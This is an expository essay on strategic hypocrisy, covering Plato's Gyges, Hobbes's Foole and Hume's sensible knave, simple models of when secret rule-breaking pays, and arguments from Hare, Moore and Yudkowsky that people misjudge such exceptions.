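# Strategic hypocrisy: whether seeming to follow norms while acting selfishly can be a rational policy

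## Hypocrisy as a policy: the question and its classic statements

Strategic hypocrisy is a deliberate policy of appearing to follow a norm while secretly breaking it whenever one expects to gain. For example, the treasurer of a small sports club collects subscriptions in cash, keeps the only set of books, and reports once a year to members who trust her and rarely ask questions. Everyone, including her, says that club money is for the club. A visiting team then pays her forty pounds to use the pitch, and she could keep the money without anyone knowing. Taking it on a whim would be a single theft, but she is following a policy if she decided long ago to be scrupulous wherever someone might check and to steal wherever nobody can. She may do this for years and keep an excellent reputation for honesty.

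Philosophers have asked since antiquity whether such a policy could be rational. The question is hardest to dismiss in the case of unusually able people. Most would-be cheats misjudge their chances or give themselves away, so they would do better to behave. Someone who is better than most at predicting consequences and hiding her conduct may do better by cheating occasionally. She would still follow the norm most of the time to protect her reputation, and would break it only in carefully chosen cases that she could hide. Her record would look much like an honest person's.

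### Neighbouring cases

In everyday speech, people use the word "hypocrite" more loosely than those philosophers who have argued that hypocrisy requires an intent to deceive. Alicke, Gordon and Rose (2012), in *Hypocrisy*, gave 959 psychology students short stories about people whose conduct clashed with their standards, and asked whether each person was a hypocrite. In one story, a teacher who smokes urges his students not to. When he was open about his smoking, 38.9% of readers called him a hypocrite, compared with 71.4% when he kept quiet about it and 90.3% when he lied. Nearly 73% applied the word to an unmarried woman who thought premarital sex was wrong but was open about having it. The philosophers' narrower sense is the useful one for strategic hypocrisy, because a person who admits her breaches gives up the reputation that the policy is meant to protect.

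Weakness of will also differs from strategic hypocrisy, because a weak-willed person breaks a rule against her own judgement and usually regrets it, while a strategic hypocrite acts on her judgement. The students in Alicke and colleagues' study mostly saw the difference. Only 11.9% condemned an anti-drugs campaigner with a severe back injury who gave in to painkillers on a single day, but 91.8% condemned her when she had no pain and took them repeatedly because she liked the feeling. The students were not consistent, though, as 83.2% called a priest a hypocrite for sleeping once with a married woman after resisting her for months.

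Lying and hypocrisy overlap but are not the same. A lie is a false statement, and the treasurer can mislead people for a long time without making one, for instance by harshly condemning a predecessor who stole. This may work better than a lie. Jordan, Sommers, Bloom and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, found that condemning other people's misconduct convinces listeners of the speaker's goodness more than directly claiming to behave well does. They also found that people judge hypocrites more harshly than those who directly lie about their own morality. In practice the treasurer will also have to lie, at the latest when she signs the accounts.

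The psychologists Tage Rai and Keith Holyoak have used the phrase "rational hypocrisy" for something else, an apparent double standard with a reason behind it. A parent who lets one child stay out until eleven and sends the other to bed at nine looks inconsistent until we learn that the children are sixteen and eight. The parent hides nothing and need not gain anything. The charge of hypocrisy rests on a disagreement about whether the two cases are alike.

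Strategic hypocrisy is closest to what the psychologist Daniel Batson called moral hypocrisy. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes this as wanting to appear moral while avoiding, if possible, the costs of being so. In a typical Batson experiment, which Alicke and colleagues summarise, participants had to divide a pleasant and an unpleasant task between themselves and someone else. Nearly all agreed that flipping a coin was the fair method. About half flipped one, and of those, 80% to 90% gave themselves the pleasant task, when a fair toss would have produced about 50%. Batson did not think moral hypocrisy was only a matter of persuading others, so some of these people may have convinced themselves that the toss was fair. A strategic hypocrite, by contrast, knows she is only seeming to follow the norm and plans to do so again.

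### Norms and the prisoner's dilemma

A norm is a shared rule of conduct that people expect of each other and enforce by praise, blame or exclusion. It lets people rely on each other without keeping watch. The club's members hand over cash because they expect the treasurer to bank it. Without that expectation, they would have to pay for an auditor or do without common funds. Each person who follows the norm gives up some chances to gain and, in exchange, benefits from everyone else's restraint. But enforcement is limited because people can only blame others for violations they find out about.

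Game theorists describe the temptation with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting (here, breaking the rule) whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Zenzinger's *The Resurgence of the Foole* ranks the outcomes for two people who have agreed to keep a rule. Each person would most like to break it while the other keeps it, followed by both keeping it, both breaking it, and finally keeping it while the other breaks it. Suppose the two people are Ann and Ben, and these outcomes are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. Each cell below lists Ann's points first and Ben's second.

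| | Ben keeps the rule | Ben breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann keeps the rule** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Ann breaks the rule** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ben keeps the rule, Ann gets 3 points by breaking it and 2 by keeping it. If Ben breaks it, she gets 1 by breaking it and 0 by keeping it. Breaking the rule is better for her either way, and the same reasoning holds for Ben. So both break it and get 1 point each, when they would have gotten 2 each if both had kept it.

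Taking turns does not help. Zenzinger considers a version in which one player moves first and the other sees the move before replying. If Ann keeps the rule, Ben gets 2 points for keeping it and 3 for breaking it, so he breaks it. Ann can work this out beforehand, so she breaks the rule at the start, and they each get 1 point again.

The agreement fails in this version because Ann knows what Ben wants. If Ben could persuade her that he keeps his word, she would keep hers, and he could collect his 3 points. Strategic hypocrisy can achieve the one outcome that an openly selfish player cannot, but it depends on other people continuing to follow the norm.

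### Three classic statements

The oldest of the famous statements is in Book 2 of Plato's *Republic*. Glaucon, who is arguing with Socrates, does not believe that injustice is the better life, but he makes the strongest case for it he can because he wants to hear it properly refuted. On the view he reports, justice is a compromise. It would be best to wrong others and escape punishment, and worst to suffer wrong with no power to retaliate. People who cannot get away with wronging others settle for laws that protect them from being wronged. This is very close to the prisoner's dilemma, without the numerical payoffs.

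Glaucon argues that people are just only because they lack the power to be otherwise. He tells the story of Gyges, a Lydian shepherd who took a gold ring from a corpse and found that turning it made him invisible. Gyges arranged to go to court as a messenger, seduced the queen, killed the king with her help and took the throne. Glaucon says that a just man and an unjust man would behave alike if each had such a ring. If someone had the ring and never used it to take what belonged to others, onlookers would think him an idiot. They would still hypocritically praise him to each other's faces, for fear of suffering injustice themselves.

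Glaucon then leaves out the magic and compares two whole lives. The unjust man commits the greatest wrongs but has the best reputation, while the just man does no wrong but is thought a villain until he dies. The defenders of injustice expect the just man to be racked, blinded and impaled. Glaucon makes the cases this extreme because, if the just man were also honoured, nobody could tell whether he cared about justice or about the honours. The comparison seems a fair test of whether justice is good in itself, but it is lopsided as advice on how to live because it leaves out the usual alternative to hypocrisy, which is to be honest and have people know it.

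Thomas Hobbes put the challenge in terms of agreements. In the chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature* in *Leviathan* (1651), he says that people must perform their covenants, which are agreements that at least one side is trusted to carry out later. He defines injustice as failing to perform a covenant. He then introduces an objector, "the Foole", who says in his heart that there is no such thing as justice. Springborg (2010) notes in *Hobbes's Fool the Insipiens, and the Tyrant-King* that this line paraphrases the Psalm about the fool who says that there is no God.

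Hobbes's Foole argues that every man has charge of his own survival and contentment, so he has no reason not to do whatever he thinks will serve them. Breaking a covenant is therefore not against reason when keeping it does not serve these ends. The Foole is thinking especially of gains so large that the winner can ignore both the reproaches and the power of other men. The leading example is an heir who kills the king, his own father, and inherits the crown. Hobbes mentions a rule of English law that seems to support the Foole, under which a rightful heir condemned for treason still receives the crown and his condemnation lapses at that instant.

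Hobbes limits the dispute to covenants that the other side has already performed, or that some power can enforce. The first case is Ben's situation after Ann has kept the rule. The Foole would tell Ben to break it if he would benefit, and Hobbes replies that nobody can reasonably rely on other people's mistakes for his safety. Secrecy plays little part in the Foole's case. He sometimes states his opinion aloud, and an heir who has seized the throne has little left to hide. The Foole becomes a strategic hypocrite only when he realizes he would do better to keep his opinion to himself.

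David Hume's version is the closest to strategic hypocrisy as defined above. In the *Conclusion* of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume argues that virtue serves the virtuous person's own interest, but admits one possible exception, justice, by which he mainly means respect for property and honest dealing. A "sensible knave" may notice that a particular act of dishonesty would add a good deal to his fortune without doing society considerable damage. The knave agrees that honesty is the best policy as a general rule, but he "observes the general rule, and takes advantage of all the exceptions". Hume confesses that he can find little to say that would satisfy such a man, and appeals instead to the peace of mind that honest people enjoy.

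*A 'Sensible Knave'?* by Pigden explains that "sensible" mostly meant intelligent or level-headed, and takes the knave to be good at reading people and staying on good terms with them. The knave can agree that society would collapse if everyone stole, but reply that his stealing won't make other people start. He doesn't set a bad example either, since nobody sees what he does. Allan, in *Answering the Free-Rider*, adds that the knave wants the rules to survive, because his cheating is profitable only when other people obey them. Allan thinks that Hume sometimes blurs the difference between an interest in having a system of rules and an interest in always obeying it. The knave always has an interest in the system existing, but only usually has an interest in obeying it.

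Pigden thinks Hume drew the exception too narrowly. Jane Austen's novels contain many characters who prosper through ingratitude, seduction or sponging on their friends, none of which is theft. Rank helps them, because a man who treats his equals and superiors decently can often exploit his inferiors without losing the esteem of anyone he needs, and he may not have to hide much.

These characters need very different skills. The ring reduces the detection probability, the chance that someone discovers a given breach, to zero for anyone who wears it. Gyges therefore needed no special talent for concealment, although the queen, his accomplice, could have talked. The Foole has no ring and relies on judging his own advantage. Before he breaks a covenant, he must know that the gain will outlast the anger of the people he has wronged. The knave needs some foresight to tell a real exception from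 an apparent one. He also needs some concealment to keep discovery unlikely, which is easier if he steals little and passes up doubtful chances.

Glaucon's perfectly unjust man has no magic ring, so he is more like the knave than like Gyges. Glaucon compares him to a skilled pilot or physician who knows his own powers and keeps within their limits. If he makes a mistake or is exposed, he can recover by using his eloquence, courage, money and friends. Glaucon's brother Adeimantus then takes over the argument and imagines someone objecting that wickedness is often difficult to conceal. The imagined reply is that "nothing great is easy", and it comes with a plan to form secret clubs and take lessons in rhetoric. Adeimantus then asks how anyone with superiority of mind, rank or wealth could be willing to honour justice. That question is much harder to settle than what Gyges should do. The ring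 removes the difficulties that a clever person without one would have to overcome, so we can learn little about the knave from a verdict on Gyges.

### Whether it is rational and whether it is right

Whether strategic hypocrisy serves the hypocrite's ends is a separate question from whether it is morally permissible. Discussions of these texts easily shift from one question to the other, and the Foole does so within a single speech. He first suggests that if a profitable breach is not against reason, it is not against justice either, which would make every profitable breach just. A few lines later he says of the murderous heir that you may call the deed injustice, "yet it can never be against reason". Here he insists only that the deed is reasonable, even if it is unjust.

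Hobbes cannot easily concede the second claim, because he wants justice itself to be a rule of reason. Zenzinger even says that the whole project of *Leviathan* fails if the Foole is right, since rational people would not make agreements that they expected each other to break. Hume can concede it more easily. He first explains why people approve of virtue, and only afterwards takes up our "interested obligation" to it, meaning whether each person gains by practising it. The knave appears in that later discussion, so a follower of Hume can admit that no argument would move the knave and still condemn him, as Allan points out, because the condemnation rests on what such inclinations do to everyone else. Glaucon and Adeimantus want more than this. They ask Socrates to show that justice is good for the person who has it, even if neither gods nor men can see it.

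Whether the treasurer's hypocrisy is rational is a separate question from whether it is wrong. If she always gains from her thefts, she is prudent, given what she wants, but she still wrongs the members. If her scheme is sure to be exposed within a year, she is also foolish, but that is a different criticism from calling her a thief. What is rational for her also depends on what she wants. The Foole and the knave want security, power or money for themselves, and the points in the table suit people like them. A treasurer who would hate to cheat her friends would assign different points to the outcomes, and for her the forty pounds might not be worth taking even if she wore the ring.

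## The argument for hypocrisy, step by step

For someone with the aims of the Foole or the knave, the argument for strategic hypocrisy has seven premises:

1. A selfish agent's rational policy is the one with the highest expected payoff to that agent.
2. Other people's trust is worth having, and they give it to those who appear to follow the norm.
3. Some breaches gain more than they risk.
4. Some agents can tell which breaches these are.
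5. Some agents can hide them.
6. An agent with both abilities can know that she has them.
7. Other people go on trusting even though such agents exist.

If all seven hold, an agent with these abilities does best by appearing honest and breaking norms in selected cases. The expected payoff of a policy is the average of its possible results, weighted by how likely each one is.

### Why the argument needs every premise

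Premise 1 links what is rational to what benefits the agent. Someone who thinks it can be rational to keep an agreement at a loss may accept the other six premises and still reject the conclusion. Premise 2 gives the agent a reason to pretend. If trust were worth nothing, she could be selfish openly. If people responded to what she did rather than what they saw, a secret breach would harm her as much as a public one. Allan makes the same point about the knave, who only has to make others believe that he is just.

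Premise 3 is only that worthwhile breaches exist. An agent who cannot tell them from the others has to take every chance to breach or none, so the argument also needs premise 4. Premise 5 overlaps with premise 3, because the risk of a breach depends partly on how well the agent hides it. The treasurer may need no skill to keep the visiting team's forty pounds once, but if she does this for years, she has to keep the books consistent and remember what she told whom.

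Hume's practical case against the knave, as Allan reconstructs it, is that cheating successfully is hard and a cheat who fails ends up worse off than if he had always been honest. Allan accepts both points as lessons of experience but denies that they hold for everyone, since a few people are intelligent enough to choose their opportunities well. That may be true, but a would-be knave cannot learn from it whether he is one of those people.

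Premise 6 fills this gap, but people who make the argument usually leave the premise unstated. Glaucon stipulates it for his unjust man. Hume is more suspicious. He describes knaves who, "with all their pretended cunning and abilities", mean to cheat in moderation but then meet a temptation they cannot resist. Someone who overrates herself will find the argument just as convincing as someone who judges herself correctly. If able people cannot tell that they are able, the argument gives them no more reason to cheat than it gives anyone else who feels confident.

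Premise 7 is about what people do because they know that knaves exist, though it is easy to confuse with the knave's remark that society will survive his thefts. The club's members can ask for a second signature on the accounts without suspecting this particular treasurer, and *The Function of Hypocrisy Norms* treats the condemnation of hypocrites as another such defence.

Hypocrisy is common, but this may be weak evidence that it pays or that the argument's premises are true. *A Theory of Hypocrisy* (2015) suggests that hypocrisy is probably more common than its strategic advantages would predict, and gives the example of anti-homosexuality preachers who turn out to be having gay affairs. If so, many hypocrites are not following a profitable policy.

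### The break-even detection probability

The treasurer can be honest, be openly selfish, breach at every chance, or breach selectively. We can compare these policies with a small model that divides her time in office into periods. Trust is worth T points to her in each period, and a breach adds g points. Each breach has a probability p of being discovered, and if it is, nobody trusts her again and she gets nothing from the next period on. The discount factor d is the value today of one point in the next period. A factor of 0.95 would suit someone who cares equally about every period but has a 5% chance of leaving office after each.

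In the model, people learn about the agent's policy only by discovering a breach. In the philosopher David Gauthier's version of the calculation, they can also read her intentions.

If she is always honest, she gets T now, dT in the next period, d²T in the one after, and so on. The total is

H = T / (1 − d).

If she breaches in every period, she gets T + g now. With probability 1 − p nobody notices, and she starts the next period in the same position. The value V of this policy therefore satisfies V = T + g + d(1 − p)V, which gives

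V = (T + g) / (1 − d(1 − p)).

Setting V equal to H and solving for p gives the break-even detection probability:

p* = g(1 − d) / (dT).

She does better by breaching every time if p is below p*, and by being honest if it is above. A breach gains her g now but has probability p of ending all future trust, which is worth dT/(1 − d) to her today. At p*, the gain equals the expected loss.

Suppose that T is 10, g is 3 and d is 0.95. Honesty is then worth 200 points, of which future trust makes up 190. The break-even probability is 3/190, or about 1.6%. Constant hypocrisy is worth about 218 points if her detection probability is 1%, but only about 166 if it is 3%. She would find it hard to tell these probabilities apart in practice, since the first means that about one breach in a hundred is discovered and the second about one in thirty-three. If she mistook 3% for 1%, she would expect to gain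 18 points over honesty but would lose 34 on average.

This makes premise 6 very demanding. If the treasurer thinks detection probabilities of 1% and 3% are equally likely, constant hypocrisy is worth about 192 points to her on average, so she should be honest. To choose hypocrisy, she would have to be at least 65% sure that the probability is 1%. She would also learn slowly from experience. After ten unnoticed breaches, she should raise her confidence in the 1% figure only from 50% to 55%, because most people with a 3% detection probability would also have got away with ten.

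Open selfishness earns the treasurer much less. If the members know her attitude from the start, she gets nothing, and if they learn it from her first open breach, she gets 13 points and then nothing. *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Telser, 1980) gives the rule that a party ends a relationship if and only if the immediate gain exceeds the expected present value of continuing. An open breach would therefore be worthwhile for the treasurer only if it gained her more than 190 points. The Foole's heir may gain enough to justify a breach, because he gets a whole kingdom, but few treasurers would.

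Economists use a very similar sum to explain unemployment. In the model of Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, employers cannot watch their workers all the time, but they fire anyone they find shirking. A worker makes an effort only if

q(V_E − V_U) ≥ e,

where q is the rate at which employers detect shirking, V_E and V_U are the lifetime values of having a job and of being unemployed, and e is the cost of the effort. The saved effort plays the part of the treasurer's g, and the advantage of having a job plays the part of trust. Shirking is more tempting when detection is rare, when workers care less about the future, and when they are likely to leave soon anyway. The treasurer's sum behaves in the same way. If her chance of leaving office after each period rose from 5% to 10%, her break-even probability would rise from 1.6% to 3.3%.

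In the lecture slides *Efficiency Wages*, Acemoglu (2024) writes the condition in terms of the wage. Part of the wage needed to prevent shirking is proportional to e/q, so that part doubles if detection becomes half as likely. Likewise, if p halves, trust must be worth twice as much to keep the treasurer honest.

If people learn that the argument relies partly on premise 7 and respond by watching more closely, raising the detection probability from 1% to 3%, hypocrisy is no longer the better policy. If they only trust everyone less, so that T falls from 10 to 5 while g stays at 3, honesty is worth just 100 points and the break-even detection probability doubles to about 3.2%. General suspicion without better checks therefore leaves honest people worse off and gives them less reason to stay honest.

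### Waiting for large gains

So far the treasurer has gained the same amount from every breach. Suppose instead that she could gain 12 points in one period out of ten, at random, and 2 points in each of the others. Her average gain is still 3, so breaching every time is worth the same as before. But she can now pass up the small gains and wait for the large ones.

| Policy | Value if p is 1% | Value if p is 3% |
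|---|---|---|
| Honest compliance | 200 | 200 |
| Open selfishness, known from the start | 0 | 0 |
| Breaching at every chance | 218 | 166 |
| Breaching only for the large gains | 220 | 212 |

Being selective hardly matters at 1%, but at 3% the selective policy beats honesty, while breaching every time does far worse. She collects 40% of the available gains and takes only a tenth of the risks. A 12-point breach breaks even at a probability of 12/190, or about 6.3%, compared with about 1.1% for a 2-point breach. This is the best version of the argument for hypocrisy, and it fits Hume's knave.

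However, the table assumes that large breaches are as easy to hide as small ones. If members check large sums more carefully and have a 10% chance of detecting a 12-point breach, the selective policy is worth only 188 points and honesty is again the better policy. Being selective also makes premise 4 harder to satisfy, since she must know in advance which gains are large, and she may estimate them badly.

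In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) tested how well people choose when to defect in a much simpler setting. A hundred students each played 24 repeated prisoner's dilemmas against a computer, which they knew would cooperate until they defected once and then defect for the rest of that game. In each round, mutual cooperation earned a student 75 points, mutual defection earned 30, and defecting while the computer cooperated earned 120. The computer detected every defection, so p was 1. Compared with mutual defection, trust was worth 45 points a round, and a breach added another 45. Under the formula, the best choice was to cooperate throughout if the chance of another round was above one half, and otherwise to defect from the start. The students always knew this chance, but only two made the best choice every time.

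Some students cooperated at first and then defected in what they may have guessed would be the last round, when the computer could no longer retaliate. With perfect foresight this would have earned 4,680 points, while the best policy without foresight earned 4,050. Students who did better on a reasoning test were more likely to try it, but few of them beat 4,050. Seventeen students reached at least 4,050 without following the best policy, helped by how long the games happened to last. These students could easily mistake luck for skill, which counts against premise 6. The experiment does not test premise 5, because nobody could hide a defection from the computer.

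### Forgiveness and further punishment

The model's harshest assumption is that one discovery ends trust for good. Hume predicts exactly this for the knave who slips, but people are often more forgiving. Suppose that in each period without trust, the treasurer has a probability r of winning it back for the next. The break-even probability becomes

p* = g(1 − d + dr) / (dT).

If r is 0.1, so that she regains trust after ten periods on average, p* rises from 1.6% to 4.6%. At a 3% detection probability, breaching every time is then worth about 217 points, compared with 166 without forgiveness. Shapiro and Stiglitz describe the extreme case, in which a fired worker finds an equally good job at once. Workers then lose nothing by being dismissed, so everyone shirks. All workers in their model are identical, so a new employer has no reason to hold a dismissal against anyone. A treasurer who moves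 to another club can count on the same fresh start only if her old club doesn't tell the new one what she did.

Experiments suggest that deception makes trust harder to win back. In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) gave 262 people, nearly all aged 19 to 22, six dollars in each of seven rounds. They could keep the money or pass it to a partner, who received triple the amount and decided how much to return. The researchers scripted the partner's choices, so that the partner returned nothing in the first two rounds and nine dollars in every later one. Half of the participants also received messages before the first two rounds that falsely promised them twelve dollars.

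Trust recovered well when the partner had only been selfish. When the partner had also lied, and made no later promise or apology, the probability of passing the money was 0.36 lower by round six, and the researchers used a model to estimate a long-run gap of 0.37. A promise to do better raised the probability of passing in the next round by 0.58 if the partner had not lied, but by only about 0.07 if he had.

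A strategic hypocrite deceives people as part of her policy, so she should expect the slower recovery. She may do even worse than the lying partner did. Participants learned each round what the partner would have returned, even if they had kept their money, so they could see him behave well without risking anything. Members who have taken the cash box away from their treasurer get no such evidence. Recovery also depends heavily on whom she has wronged. *How Implicit Beliefs Influence Trust Recovery* found that people who believed moral character can change were more likely to trust again after an apology and good behaviour than those who believed it cannot.

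She has better prospects if her breach looks like an accident. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which chance sometimes changed a player's intended move. Where cooperation could be stable, successful players did not retaliate after a first defection. The open-science project FORRT records one replication of the study, and it succeeded. Forty missing pounds can look like an arithmetic error, so the club might reasonably let it pass too.

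But a hypocrite can exploit this leniency. If the members always overlook one discovery and go on as before, the treasurer can breach until they discover a breach and be honest from then on. This policy is worth about 238 points at a 3% detection probability, and it beats honesty at any detection probability because the first discovery carries no penalty.

Punishment beyond lost trust works in the other direction. If discovery also brings a fine or a prison sentence that costs her F points immediately, she risks F as well as her future trust, and the break-even probability becomes

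p* = g / (dT/(1 − d) + F).

A penalty of 190 points would halve it to about 0.8%. At a detection probability of 1%, constant hypocrisy would then be worth about 187 points, 13 fewer than honesty. Schlicht (1985), in *Dismissal vs. Fines as a Discipline Device*, points out that dismissal deters workers only if it leaves them worse off. A fine can deter even when a new job, or a new club, is easy to find.

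Shapiro and Stiglitz consider a similar device, a bond that workers pay in advance and lose if the firm finds them shirking. Some workers could not afford one. The bond would also tempt the firm to accuse honest workers to keep their money, and outsiders could not easily tell who was right. The treasurer's sum assumes that honest people never lose trust or face penalties. If false accusations are common, honesty is worth less than 200 points, so hypocrisy needs a smaller payoff to be the better policy.

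## Judging when breaking a rule will pay

In the calculations above, the treasurer knew what each breach would gain her and how likely the members were to discover it. In practice she has to estimate both. Premise 4 is that some people estimate well enough to pick out the breaches that will leave them better off, and premise 6 is that these people can know that they estimate this well. Better foresight does a lot to support premise 4 but much less to support premise 6.

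### Archangels and proles

Someone who could foresee everything would not need rules. The philosopher R. M. Hare (1978), in *Moral Conflicts*, calls such a being an archangel. The archangel has superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, so in a new situation he sees at once what each possible act would lead to. The prole, whose name Hare borrows from Orwell's *1984*, is at the other extreme. He cannot think critically even when he has plenty of time, and has to get his rules from other people. Hare thinks everyone resembles both to some extent.

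Hare's archangel is impartial. He chooses only what he could accept in anyone's position, so he would not steal from a sports club just because he could hide it. But a selfish person needs rules for the same reason as a moral one, which Hare illustrates with seat belts. Suppose belts reduce the risk of injury in 95% of severe collisions and increase it in the other 5%, for instance when the car catches fire and an unbelted driver would have been thrown clear. It is still rational to wear a belt on every journey, because drivers, unlike an archangel, don't know beforehand which kind of collision they will have.

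People also "cook" their reasoning, as Hare puts it, to suit their own interests. Someone in trouble easily persuades himself that a lie would help him a lot and do little harm to anyone else, when the indirect harm is much greater. Hare therefore wants people to have rules built into their characters, so that they feel bad about breaking them. He refuses to call these "rules of thumb", because an engineer who departs from a rule of thumb feels no guilt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* gives the example of a rule that permits adultery when a marriage is breaking up anyway. This rule might have better results than a complete ban if everyone applied it correctly, but the ban may do more good in practice because would-be seducers are good at finding excuses.

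The treasurer has less to deceive herself about than these people. She knows that she is stealing and does not need to believe that the members would approve. But she would like to believe that nobody will find out, and her whole policy depends on that belief.

The treasurer also has a lot to work out. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, model an agent who must decide how many people and interactions to consider and how many steps ahead to trace a plan's effects. Checking one plan takes more effort as either number grows, and the agent has many plans to compare. Three options at each of ten steps produce 59,049 plans. Kanwal and colleagues treat ethical theories as efficient shortcuts for agents who cannot do all this reasoning, and judge a shortcut by how much worse it does than unlimited reasoning would. Their model is about moral value, but a thief faces the same problem.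 The treasurer would have to consider what the visiting captain might mention to a member, whether his club keeps receipts, and what she will say if someone asks about either. She will probably check a few of these possibilities and ignore the rest.

Hare declines to say when people should think like archangels, because that depends on each person's powers. He says we have to know ourselves to tell how far we can play the archangel without becoming "fallen archangels". His point is the same as premise 6, and he does not claim that many people satisfy it.

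Bernard Williams and J. L. Mackie objected that the two ways of thinking conflict. Someone who believes that a rule is only a device for people with poor judgement may not stick to it when tempted, especially if she thinks her own judgement is good. Hare replied that a military commander can think simultaneously about tactics, the aim of victory and the principles he learned in training. That is true, but a commander has no reason to feel guilty when he departs from a principle in order to win. Hare's rules are supposed to restrain people even when they see an advantage in breaking them, and they would hardly restrain the knave, who already regards honesty as a device.

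### Moore's case against exceptions

G. E. Moore (1903), in *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, goes further than Hare and concludes that nobody should ever break a rule that is both generally useful and generally practised. He accepts that breaking such a rule is sometimes best, but argues that "we can never know which those cases are". If keeping the rule is best in the large majority of cases, it is probably best in any particular case. To justify an exception, a person would need to know what effects the breach would have and how good or bad they would be, and Moore thinks people know far too little about either. Their judgement is usually biased as well, because the question tends to come up only when they strongly want something that the breach would bring.

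Moore also argues that a justified breach sets a bad example, because other people will notice its resemblance to ordinary wrongdoing and overlook the special circumstances that justified it. The knave avoids this by keeping his breaches secret. However, Moore thinks that a breach also affects the person who commits it, because anyone who has once approved of a generally wrong act is more likely to approve of it again when the circumstances no longer justify it. If he is right, the treasurer's first careful theft will make her less careful about the next. Moore offers no evidence for this, but Hume expected his knaves to fail in the same way.

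Moore even thinks that society is right to punish someone who was justified in breaking a rule, because leniency would encourage others to break it without justification. On this view, the treasurer could not escape punishment by proving that her calculation was correct.

Moore's argument needs some changes before it applies to the knave. He asks which act has the best results overall, while she asks which is best for her. Most thefts may make the world worse without making the thief worse off. To use Moore's reasoning against her, we would need to know how often breaches of a given kind benefit the people who commit them, which is hard to find out because successful cheats do not report their results. "Never" is also too strong a conclusion, because good evidence about a particular case can outweigh a general presumption, and an archangel would always have such evidence.

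### Hobbes's reply to the Foole

Hobbes begins his reply to the Foole with a similar argument about the rule-breaker's own interest. He says we should judge an act by what the person could foresee. If a man does something that can be expected to destroy him, and an accident he could not have foreseen turns it to his benefit, he still acted unwisely.

He then argues that covenant-breakers are in this position. Where there is no common power to keep the peace, nobody can defend himself by his own strength or wit, so everyone needs allies. A man who breaks his covenant in effect declares that he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him. Allies would accept or keep him only if they misjudged him, and he cannot reasonably count on that. Hobbes says much the same of the heir who kills for the crown. The heir may succeed, but he could not reasonably have expected to, and others learn from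 his success to try the same thing.

The reply works well against the Foole who states his opinion aloud, but less well against a hypocrite who keeps it secret. One step in Zenzinger's reconstruction of the argument is that allies will shut out people who break agreements, but they can do this only if they know who those people are. Some of the mistakes other people make are also easy to predict, and much of the knave's skill consists in knowing which ones they will make. The members of the treasurer's club rarely ask questions, and she can count on that about as safely as she can count on their subscriptions.

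The stakes matter too. In Hobbes's state of war, a man whose allies cast him out will die, so even a small chance of this would outweigh most gains. The treasurer, if caught, would lose only her position and some friends. Hobbes's first point still applies to her, that a breach must be judged by what she could foresee and not by how it turned out. Whether she should commit it therefore depends on how accurately she can predict the consequences.

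### Estimates that look better than they are

The net value of a breach is what the treasurer gains from it minus her expected loss from discovery. Suppose the net values of the breaches open to her follow a bell curve with an average of −5 points and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 5. About 16% of these breaches would then benefit her. She can only estimate the true values. Her estimates are right on average, but their random errors also have a standard deviation of 5.

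Now she comes across a breach that looks worth +2. It might be a good breach that she has judged correctly, or a bad one that she has judged too favourably. Since bad breaches are much more common, she should suspect the latter. Her best guess combines her estimate with the average for all breaches:

expected true value = w × estimate + (1 − w) × average, where w = s² / (s² + e²).

Here s is the standard deviation of the true values and e is that of her errors. If both are 5, w is 0.5 and the breach is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−5) = −1.5 points, so she should follow the rule. If e is only 2.5, w rises to 0.8 and the breach is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−5) = +0.6 points, so she should break it.

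Better foresight therefore widens the range of justified exceptions. With an error of 5, she should break the rule only if doing so looks worth more than 5 points. With an error of 2.5, the threshold falls to 1.25 points, and an archangel could act on any estimate above zero. The table shows what she would gain on average from 100 opportunities.

| Policy | Error of 5 | Error of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
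| Never breaching | 0 | 0 |
| Breaching whenever the estimate is above zero | −10 | +27 |
| Breaching only when the estimate is above the break-even level | +13 | +30 |

If her error is 5 and she doesn't adjust her estimates for it, she commits about 24 breaches. She expects to gain about 4 points from each but loses 0.4 on average, so she would have done better to be honest. If she allows for her error, she commits only about 8 breaches and makes a net gain. A perfect forecaster would gain 42 points.

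But to allow for her error, she has to know how large it is. If it is really 5 and she believes it is 2.5, she commits about 19 breaches, expecting to gain nearly 60 points, but gains only about 1. Desire can also distort her estimates, as Moore pointed out. If wishful thinking adds 3 points to every estimate without her noticing, she gains only 6 points instead of 13, even if she is right about the size of her random errors.

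The example supports caution only because breaches lose 5 points on average. If they gained 5 on average, she should, by the same formula, commit some breaches that looked slightly unprofitable. In the earlier model of the treasurer's finances, even a small probability of detection made a typical breach lose money, so an unfavourable average is plausible wherever people check at all carefully. Someone who works where nobody ever checks needs less foresight.

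### Ethical injunctions

In *Ethical Injunctions*, Yudkowsky argues that people should distrust any reasoning for breaking a serious moral rule. He defines an ethical injunction as a rule against doing something even when it seems right, because the person is more likely to have made a mistake than to have found a real exception. He compares such exceptions to winning lottery tickets, which exist in every draw although nobody can justifiably buy one. In the selection example, a breach that looks worth +2 has only a 34% chance of being a real gain if the treasurer's error is 5.

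Yudkowsky gives two main reasons to distrust the judgment that breaking a rule will pay. The first is that human minds are "corrupted hardware". When somebody concludes that he should rob banks for the greater good, it is more likely that he has been corrupted than that he has found a case where robbery is right. The second is that some acts are "black swan bets", which usually go well but occasionally go disastrously wrong for reasons the person never considered. Secret breaches often have this pattern. Suppose a breach gains 2 points 99 times in 100 and loses 300 points the other time. It loses about 1 point on average, yet someone who commits fifty such breaches has a 60% chance of never taking a loss. Yudkowsky adds that liars must keep protecting a lie from every truth that might expose it.

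The first reason applies less directly to the knave than to the altruistic bank robber, because the knave knows that he is acting for himself. He may still be deceived about his chances of success. The second reason applies equally to both.

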